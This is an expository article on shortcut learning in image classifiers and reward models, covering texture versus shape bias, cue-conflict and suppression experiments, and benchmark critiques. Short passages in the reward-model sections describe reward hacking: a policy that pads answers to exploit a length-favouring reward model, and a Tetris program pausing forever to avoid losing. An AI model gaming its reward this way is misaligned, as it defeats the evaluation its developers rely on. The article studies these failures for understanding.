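# Texture and background shortcuts in image classifiers and learned evaluators

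## What shortcuts are, and four ways a model can depend on a cue

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue that accompanies the target in the training distribution, and that fails when the cue and the target no longer occur together. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph "cow" because it contains grass does well on cows in pastures and badly on cows on beaches. The grass is a proxy feature, the cue that the shortcut uses in place of the intended one. Researchers have studied shortcuts mostly in object-recognition models, where cues are easy to see and fairly easy to alter. Shortcuts also arise in learned evaluators, which are models trained to grade text or images as a human judge would. They can do more damage there, because developers often train other models to get higher grades from these evaluators.

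### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three (red, green and blue) for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a convolutional network, the type behind most of the early results on shortcuts, the first layers combine only neighbouring pixels and the later ones combine larger regions. The last layer yields one score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two classes, A and B, the formula reduces to

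P(A) = σ(zA − zB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 for class A gives 0.953.

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns that describe them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, but "ImageNet" usually means the subset of 1000 categories used in a yearly contest. The contest photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled them by hand. Each photograph has one correct label, which for the classification task names the object but doesn't give its location. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which programs also had to locate the object, to test whether the programs had learned the object's own appearance or its surroundings.

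### Why training for accuracy permits shortcuts

During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training photographs. This procedure doesn't specify what information in an image the network should use, as Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They add that texture and shape are so often correlated in natural images that it is hard to tell which matters to a network without separating the two.

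Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, adds to the difficulty. For each photograph, it equals −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the gap between their scores has size 1 − p. An untrained network starts at about p = 0.5, so the gradient's size is about 0.5. If the network learns a texture that alone raises p to 0.982, the gradient shrinks to 0.018, which leaves little signal for learning the object's shape as well.

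Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, bringing failures from vision, language and game-playing under one definition. They sort decision rules by how far each one generalises. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on new examples from the same source but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on both. Most benchmarks draw their test images from the same source as their training images, so a high score cannot show whether a model has learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

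In their toy example, every training picture showed either a star at the top right or bottom left, or a moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two shapes: classifying by outline, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A small, fully connected network learned to use position. It easily classified new pictures that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the label. A convolutional network's design would have prevented it from learning this rule, so the shortcuts available to a model depend on its architecture as well as its data.

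More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show them on grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Using this and the hospital's pneumonia rate, the network made reasonably good predictions, but it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

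The example of the cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran three photographs through a commercial image tagger in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. For a cow on a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five top labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture it got no closer than "mammal". Three pictures only illustrate the problem, but the researchers also measured it by training classifiers on photographs from fixed wildlife cameras and testing them at the same sites and at new ones. The error rate was 19.06% at familiar sites and 41.04% at new ones. Training and testing on pictures cropped to the animal lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new sites, so scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also change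 from site to site.

### Texture, shape and background

In a photo of a cow, texture is the repeated, fine-grained pattern of the hide, which is recognisable from a small patch. Global shape is the outline and arrangement of the whole animal, and local shape is the contours of its parts, such as the curve of a horn. The background is every pixel outside the labelled object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) define texture and shape similarly and treat colour as a third feature.

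Global and local shape are easy to confuse. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with two pictures of a bear. People readily recognise the plain silhouette, but the scrambled photograph is much harder to make out, even though it keeps the fur and the surroundings. Scrambling the parts of a silhouette destroys its global shape but leaves many of the local edges intact. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* returns to this manipulation. Texture and local shape are harder to separate, because a patterned surface has contours of its own. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) includes test images whose supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from.

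Texture is part of an object, unlike background, so a rule based on texture is not automatically a shortcut. A zebra's stripes, for example, are good evidence of a zebra. Such a rule becomes a problem when a model identifies objects by texture alone and so classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is subjective. For everyday objects, though, most people would choose shape.

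### Models that judge

A learned evaluator is any trained model whose output is used as a judgement of quality. Examples include model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, and metrics that score how good an image looks. Reward models, which learn from human comparisons, are the easiest to express mathematically. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common construction, a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs the score.

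The training data record which of two responses a person preferred. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, hired labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model then has to predict each choice through the Bradley–Terry formula, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons:

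P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The loss is −log of this probability for the response the person preferred, averaged over all pairs. This is the two-class classifier's loss with two responses in place of two classes. As before, once any cue predicts the labellers' choices well, there is little push to learn another.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Add any function c(x) of the prompt to both, and it cancels:

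[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a term. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition. They also imply the same best policy (the policy is the model trained to score well with the evaluator), at least in the standard set-up, where a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and scores for answers to different prompts are not comparable without some further convention. The InstructGPT team adopted a partial one, shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. In practice, finding out what a reward depends on requires a second response for comparison.

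Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, explicitly apply the idea of a shortcut from image classifiers to reward models. They divide the features of a response into those that people meant to reward and those that merely accompanied the preferred answers, such as length or an agreeable tone. A reward model has learned a shortcut if it ranks far fewer pairs correctly when the second kind of feature no longer accompanies the preferred answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, point out that a longer preferred response does no harm if the model's preference stays stable when the extra length is neutralised, so a skewed dataset alone does not show that a model has learned a shortcut.

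Reward models differ from object classifiers in two ways that matter for testing. First, their labels are less consistent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy. With that much disagreement, errors caused by a shortcut are hard to tell from real differences of taste. Second, a policy trained against a reward model generates new inputs for it, and generates more of whatever scores well. Geirhos and colleagues linked shortcuts to reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward function, citing a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

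### Four questions about one cue

"Does the model depend on texture?" can mean at least four things, and different experiments address them.

One can set two cues against each other and see which decides the output. The answer is the model's cue preference. A cue-conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, and the usual summary is the shape bias,

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

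where N counts the decisions that match each cue. Decisions that match neither drop out of the sum. The well-known claim of 2019 that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture rests on this kind of test.

Cue reliance is how much performance on ordinary inputs falls when a cue is removed. Experimenters measure it with a suppression, a transformation that weakens one cue and is meant to leave the others intact. Burgert and colleagues argue that preference and reliance can differ in both directions. A cue may win a conflict because it is more salient rather than more predictive, and a model may rely heavily on a cue that loses. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also argues that conflict tests measure which cue dominates when cues disagree, rather than what ordinary recognition needs. Neither conflict tests nor suppression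 tests show what a network has failed to encode, because information about shape may be present and usable even when other cues overshadow it in the final decision. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem.

A part of the input is sufficient if the model, given only that part, still makes the same decision with confidence above a set threshold. A minimal set of pixels or words with this property is called a sufficient input subset (SIS), and one image can contain several.

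Finally, local sensitivity is how much the output changes when part of the input changes very slightly. A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that is meant to show how much that part influenced the output. In the simplest version, each pixel's score is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel.

### One model, four answers

A model with two classes and two cues is enough to make the answers diverge. Let s and t be 1 if a class's shape or texture is present in the image and 0 if not, and let

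P(A) = σ(3(sA − sB) + 4(tA − tB)).

The table gives P(A) for this model and for a comparison model that has no access to shape, for which P(A) = σ(4(tA − tB)).

| Image | Two-cue model | Texture-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture of A | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Shape of A, no texture | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| Texture of A, no shape | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Shape of A, texture of B | 0.269 | 0.018 |

On the conflict image, the two-cue model outputs B with probability 0.731. Over many such images its shape bias would be zero, so an experimenter would call it texture-driven. The texture-only model would also have a shape bias of zero. Removing texture distinguishes the two models, because the two-cue model still outputs A with probability 0.953 and loses no accuracy, while the texture-only model's accuracy falls to chance.

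The two-cue model also passes the removal test for shape, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that it relies on neither cue. Its confidence changes by 0.046 without texture and 0.017 without shape, so whether an effect appears can depend on the measure. Whether a cue is sufficient similarly depends on the threshold. At 0.95 either cue alone suffices, at 0.97 only texture does, and at 0.99 the model needs both.

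If s and t are strengths that can vary continuously, the local sensitivity to each cue is the derivative of P(A) with respect to its strength. With p = P(A), the derivative is 4p(1 − p) for the texture of A and 3p(1 − p) for its shape. These values are 0.0036 and 0.0027 on the ordinary image, and 0.79 and 0.59 on the conflict image. The ratio of texture to shape is four to three on both images, but the values are over 200 times smaller on the ordinary image, where the output is already close to 1 and hardly changes. A map of raw derivatives would therefore be almost blank for the image that the model classifies most confidently.

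Which answer matters depends on how the cue will fail in use. If t is the scene behind the object instead of its texture, and class A is "cow", then a cow in front of a blank wall is a removal, which the two-cue model handles. A cow on a beach is a conflict if the beach counts as evidence for another class, and the model misclassifies it. Testing only with blank backgrounds would miss this failure.

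The formula also describes a reward model with r = 3s + 4t, where s is now a correct answer and t a long one. The model ranks every test pair correctly if the correct answer is also the longer one. But it scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one, with a preference probability of 0.731. A policy trained against this model gains 4 points by padding a short answer and 3 by correcting a wrong one.

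## Images that set shape against texture

To measure a network's cue preference, an experimenter needs images whose shape and texture point to different classes. Photographs almost never do, so Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, manufactured them. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" first compares people and networks on black silhouettes and line drawings made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. People recognised both much better than the networks did. But a network trained on photographs has never processed a line drawing, and it may fail for that reason alone. Conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by keeping the general look of a photograph while replacing the object's texture with that of a different object.

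### Making a cat with an elephant's skin

The images came from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. It passes both pictures through a convolutional network, whose layers produce feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a given pattern appears at each position. An optimiser then adjusts the pixels of a third picture. It pulls the feature maps towards those of the first picture, which preserves the layout of the object, and it pulls a table called the Gram matrix towards that of the second picture. For feature maps Fᵢ and Fⱼ, the entry in this table is

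Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p),

where p runs over all positions. The sum keeps a record of which patterns occur together and discards where they occur, so it describes a surface better than an outline.

The object pictures covered 16 categories, including cat, bottle, chair and truck, with ten pictures per category. The texture pictures covered the same categories, with three per category. Animal textures were skin or fur, and textures for manufactured objects showed many of the same object together, such as bottles side by side. The experimenters kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280 (16 × 16 × 5). In 80 of these the two categories are the same, which leaves 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict.

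Ten people classified the images in a dark booth. Each trial showed a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and then a noise pattern for 200 to interrupt further visual processing. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons, and knew that no answer counted as right or wrong. The networks classified the same images, and the experimenters mapped the 1000 ImageNet classes onto the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

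When people chose a category that matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. This percentage, called the shape bias, was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that appears in most of the later experiments. For three other standard networks, it was 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). These percentages exclude choices that matched neither shape nor texture, which were a substantial share for both people and networks.

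In one control, Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click the texture, but these participants still showed a substantial shape bias. In another, they made the conflicting images differently, by filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the strength of that preference depends on how the experimenter combines the cues.

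### Training on repainted photographs

Networks might rely on texture because local patterns alone may be enough to do well on ImageNet. Some evidence comes from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still placed the correct ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this by building Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained and tested on this dataset, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% accuracy but the 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0%, evidently because the repainting had destroyed most of the useful local patterns. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, with no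 change of architecture.

The effect on accuracy and robustness was more mixed. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the error score (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.13 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.18 | 77.3 |
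| Both together | 74.59 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.72 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues credited the gains in robustness to shape, which noise and weather disturb less than they disturb texture. The second row doesn't fit that explanation well. The network trained only on repainted photographs had a strong shape bias, but its overall error on ImageNet-C was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. It handled noise better but did worse on three of the four kinds of blur, on brightness changes and on JPEG compression. On a separate set of distortions, it beat the ordinary network on almost every type, but again not on blurring. The clear improvement on ImageNet-C came from training on both datasets, which also exposes a network to a much wider range of appearances.

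### Why ImageNet training favours texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the preference for texture came from the networks or from their training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ambiguous images, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. Their cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that the two tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which shows that convolution does not prevent a network from learning shape.

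The way training images are cropped affects how much an ImageNet classifier relies on shape. Developers usually train the network on random crops that cover 8% to 100% of a photograph and are stretched to a standard size. These crops often cut through the object's outline but leave its surface intact. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

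Altering colours and adding blur and noise had a larger effect. Combined with larger crops and longer training, these alterations raised the shape bias to 62.2%, with an accuracy of 71.1%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The training used no repainted photographs. But the network still matched the shape on only 38.3% of conflict images and the texture on 23.3%, so it matched neither on more than a third.

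SimCLR trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network on labels but with SimCLR's alterations, its shape bias was 40.4%, which suggests that the alterations, more than the training objective, caused the increase. Shape bias was 32.3% for a network trained without labels to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and 14.4% for one trained without labels to match altered copies of single photographs.

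Architecture also had modest effects. A ResNet-50 whose convolutions were replaced with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, scored 20.2%, while the comparable original scored 23.2%. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

### Shape information that the output neglects

A network may encode shape without using it in its decision. To test for this, Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to the activity in their later layers. Classifiers fitted to AlexNet's last convolutional layer correctly identified a conflict image's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. At the corresponding stage of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Shape became harder to recover in the layers closer to the output, so some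 of the shape information is lost there.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found the same thing with a different method. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained it on repainted images, changing only the normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift the feature maps. The convolutional filters stayed the same. On 400 conflict images, the number of decisions that matched the shape rose from 63 to 130. For reweighting alone to have that effect, the filters must already have extracted a good deal of usable shape information.

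It is less clear how complete this shape information is. *Shape or Texture* (2021) argues that recovering a category label from a layer does not show, pixel by pixel, what shape the layer encodes. A classifier could label an image "cat" from the contour of an ear without representing the whole outline. Decoding experiments therefore show that these networks retain some shape information, but not how much of it is global.

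### Whether a higher shape bias helps

Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether shape bias caused the robustness that Geirhos and colleagues had found. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and 20 ImageNet classes, and varied the components of the repainted images separately. Some networks trained on edge maps, which show white contours on black with no surface detail. Others trained on repainted edge maps, or on repainted edge maps blended half and half with the original photographs. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives their decisions on the 100 conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes, the shape bias calculated from those decisions, and accuracy averaged over 15 corruptions.

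| Additional training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

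Additional training on edge maps made the network much more likely to classify by shape, but slightly less robust than it was without that training. The most robust network had only a moderate shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

Their ranking of the networks depends on the measure. They counted shape decisions, and the network trained on edge maps made more of them (46) than the one trained on repainted photographs (34). The usual ratio, shape decisions divided by shape and texture decisions combined, reverses the order because the network trained on repainted photographs almost never chose the texture. Neither ranking matches the order of the networks' robustness, so the conclusion holds with either measure.

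Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a relationship between shape bias and accuracy on a larger scale. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, testing them on photographs similar to ImageNet's, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, sketches and other renditions, and images altered by adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to cause an error. Unexpectedly, the most consistent pattern was that accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as shape bias rose.

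Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial attacks to the training images. Among these, performance rose and then fell as shape bias increased, and on sketches and attacks it peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated only with performance on sketches and renditions, and the correlation was moderate. The correlation for sketches is easy to explain, since a sketch lacks the texture that a photograph of the object would show.

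Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite relationship across 16 high-performing networks of different designs, where those with higher ordinary accuracy also had a higher shape bias. The two results are compatible. Better architectures may extract more information of every kind, including shape, while training methods that suppress texture remove a cue that is useful on ordinary photographs. Neither correlation is a reason for a developer to treat a rise in shape bias as an improvement in itself.

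### Models that also process language

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image, so an experimenter can change the question while keeping the image fixed. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reworded the prompt to mention shape or texture and measured again the models' preference between the two. The wording shifted this preference in both directions without significantly changing accuracy. Prompts that asked for shape gave results close to those of neutral prompts, while prompts that asked for texture changed the answers more. For two of the models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, automatically generated prompts shifted the preference towards texture more effectively than hand-written ones.

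The shape bias of such a model depends on both the model and the prompt. The result also agrees with the decoding experiments, since a prompt could hardly bring out a texture answer if the model had kept no texture information.

Language can also influence the preference during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared image encoders trained with and without language guidance, using conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with low-resolution images. The ordinary encoders mostly followed texture, while the guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. So texture preference still occurs in newly trained networks, at least in those trained on small labelled datasets.

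### Objections to the images and the score

All these measurements use the 2018 conflict images or close variants of them. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, published in March 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that both the images and the scoring are unsound.

The first objection to conflict images is that they do not fully separate shape from texture. Style transfer defines both by a network's internal features, which may not match what people mean by the words. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognised each class in conflict images with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and from edges. Recognition by the supposed shape cue correlated mostly with recognition from edges, and hardly with recognition from silhouettes. Recognition by the supposed texture cue also correlated to some extent with recognition from shapes. Burgert and colleagues add that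 colour is mixed in with the cues too, and that the silhouette-like icons on the response screen may have guided unsure participants towards shape.

Style transfer also gives no control over how strong each cue is. A keyboard under an elephant's skin can become unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, and the participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. People can't choose a texture they can't name, so the 95.9% shape preference in the original human results may partly reflect textures that people failed to identify. This does not explain the networks' behaviour, since they followed the texture anyway.

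Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise while the network gets worse at both. Kim and colleagues produced such a case by quantising ResNets (storing their numbers with fewer bits). As they went from 32 bits down to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell and shape preference on the old images rose.

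Their last objection is that the networks choose among 1000 classes, but the test counts only those that belong to its 16 categories. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second. Rabbit isn't among the 16, so the test records "cat", even though it wasn't the network's first choice. With this restriction, ImageNet-trained CNNs match the shape on an average of 20% of the old images and the texture on 30%. When all 1000 classes count, the averages drop to 4% and 21%. Three quarters of the networks' first choices therefore match neither cue, and the shape bias describes only the remaining quarter.

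Restricting the labels changes ResNet-50's shape preference very little. On the old images, the ratio is 0.22 with restricted labels and 0.18 or 0.19 (Kim and colleagues give both values) with all labels. The restriction inflates the number of images the network seems to recognise, but it cannot explain ResNet-50's texture preference.

### Scoring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains either a shape cue or a texture cue, but not both. For a shape image, software cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it takes patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them to fill the frame. Ten classes, including clock and hourglass, are used only for shape images, and ten others, including strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, only for texture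 images. Each class has 300 source photographs, for a total of 6,000.

The score uses the network's ranking of all its labels. If the correct label comes first, the image earns 1, if it comes second, 1/2, and if it comes hundredth, 1/100. Averaging over N images gives a sensitivity for each cue:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ.

Texture preference is then the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Because this is still a ratio, sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same preference as 0.80 and 0.20. The improvement is that the two sensitivities are reported alongside it.

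One adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a shape preference of 0.74 on the old images, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary network. On REFINED-BIAS, which scores shape and texture separately, its shape sensitivity is 0.43, against 0.56 for the ordinary network, and its texture sensitivity is also lower. Its high score on the old test evidently did not come from better recognition of shape. Quantisation also reduces both sensitivities, as one would expect from damage to a network.

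CNN designs with larger receptive fields are more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. A receptive field is the region of the image that can affect a single unit in the network. OpenCLIP models are pretrained on very large collections of images paired with text. With the old images, only one of three OpenCLIP versions shows a significant preference, while REFINED-BIAS finds a significant shape preference in all three.

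Kim and colleagues report that ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new benchmark, against 0.77 on the old one. (The sensitivities they list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) The new benchmark can still detect a strong texture preference, as it does for the 9-pixel BagNet, with sensitivities of 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, and a preference of 0.93.

### How much the choice of classes matters

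The shape and texture images in REFINED-BIAS show different objects, so the ratio compares recognising a clock by its outline with recognising a strawberry by its surface, and it must depend on how hard each set is. If half of the ten texture classes were harder, and ResNet-50's sensitivity on them were 0.30, its texture preference would drop to about 0.44 with no change in the network. The chosen sets are not equally easy for people, who identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A value near 0.5 therefore does not by itself show that a network favours neither shape nor texture.

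Kim and colleagues' own results show that the choice of classes can determine the benchmark's findings. They expected four groups of training methods to raise shape preference and adversarial training to leave it unchanged, and with their chosen classes all five results matched. When they repeated the test with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training produced a significant shift. They see this as a reason to use distinctive classes, since an unrecognisable cue provides no information. These comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show how much ResNet-50's own figure of 0.49 would change with different classes.

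Selecting individual images by hand seems to matter much less. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without that step and reached the same conclusions, but they kept the 20 classes.

The old categories were not neutral either. Kim and colleagues point out that many of them, such as boat and car, have clear silhouettes and plain metal surfaces. That alone should have favoured shape, yet ResNet-50 still followed texture. This may be because the images mixed the cues unequally, or because the model really is biased towards texture. Testing this would require conflict images that combine cues of known and equal strength, and REFINED-BIAS contains no conflict images.

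The values 0.49 and 0.77 therefore measure different quantities. The new benchmark measures how well a network performs with one cue alone, which is closer to sufficiency than to cue preference. A network can score almost equally on the two cues separately and still classify by texture whenever they disagree, as the two-cue model with weights of 3 and 4 does.

A conflict test with clean, balanced images would determine which cue a model follows when shape and texture point to different classes, but not how much the model relies on each cue. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time.

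## Removing shape, texture or colour from images

Before Burgert and colleagues removed cues from images, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNets, networks that cannot use global shape. The 9-pixel BagNet was given above as an example of a strongly texture-dependent model.

### Networks limited to small patches

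Brendel and Bethge started from a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 × 3 convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, with 1 × 1 convolutions, which do not. Each unit in the last convolutional layer then depends on a single square patch of the image. A linear classifier gives every patch a score for every class, and the network averages these scores:

z(c) = (1/n) Σₚ e(c, p),

where e(c, p) is the evidence for class c in patch p, and n is the number of patches. The position of a patch doesn't enter the formula. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore contain more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of one.

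A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels placed the correct ImageNet label among its top five 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, it did so 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues cited similar evidence from an earlier classifier that used only a full network's Gram matrix and performed almost as well as the network itself.

Local information includes more than texture, though. The patches with the strongest evidence showed local shapes, such as beaks for flamingos, keys for typewriters, and the line between suit and neck for bridegrooms. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest patches often showed a proxy feature, human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

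BagNets show that local features are enough for high accuracy, but an ordinary network might still use global shape. Brendel and Bethge tested this by scrambling photographs with a texture-synthesis program that keeps the Gram matrices and discards the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the scrambling made the task much harder for people.

They also masked several separated patches, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by masking each patch alone adds up exactly to the evidence lost by masking them all, provided the masks are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved similarly for image parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks combined distant parts more. VGG-16 therefore closely resembles a BagNet, but the resemblance is weaker for ResNet-50, the network at the centre of the later dispute.

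### Suppressing one cue at a time

In a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Burgert and colleagues altered the images and left the networks unchanged. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each. To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while mostly preserving strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

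Twenty people classified the images. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from written category names, rather than the silhouette icons used in the 2018 experiment, or answered "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

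| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows show that architecture alone does not determine this reliance. Longer training with more varied image alterations more than doubled the accuracy the model retained under the 6 × 6 shuffle. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

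For the standard ResNet-50, weakening texture did slightly more damage than disrupting global shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle is therefore the only evidence for the claim that shape matters more than texture.

Another experiment suppressed two of the three cues at once. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adapted to several collections of photographs, was most accurate when only shape remained and less accurate when only texture remained. It lost almost all its accuracy when only colour remained.

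### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial images, using a ResNet-50 throughout. The datasets differ in their number of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

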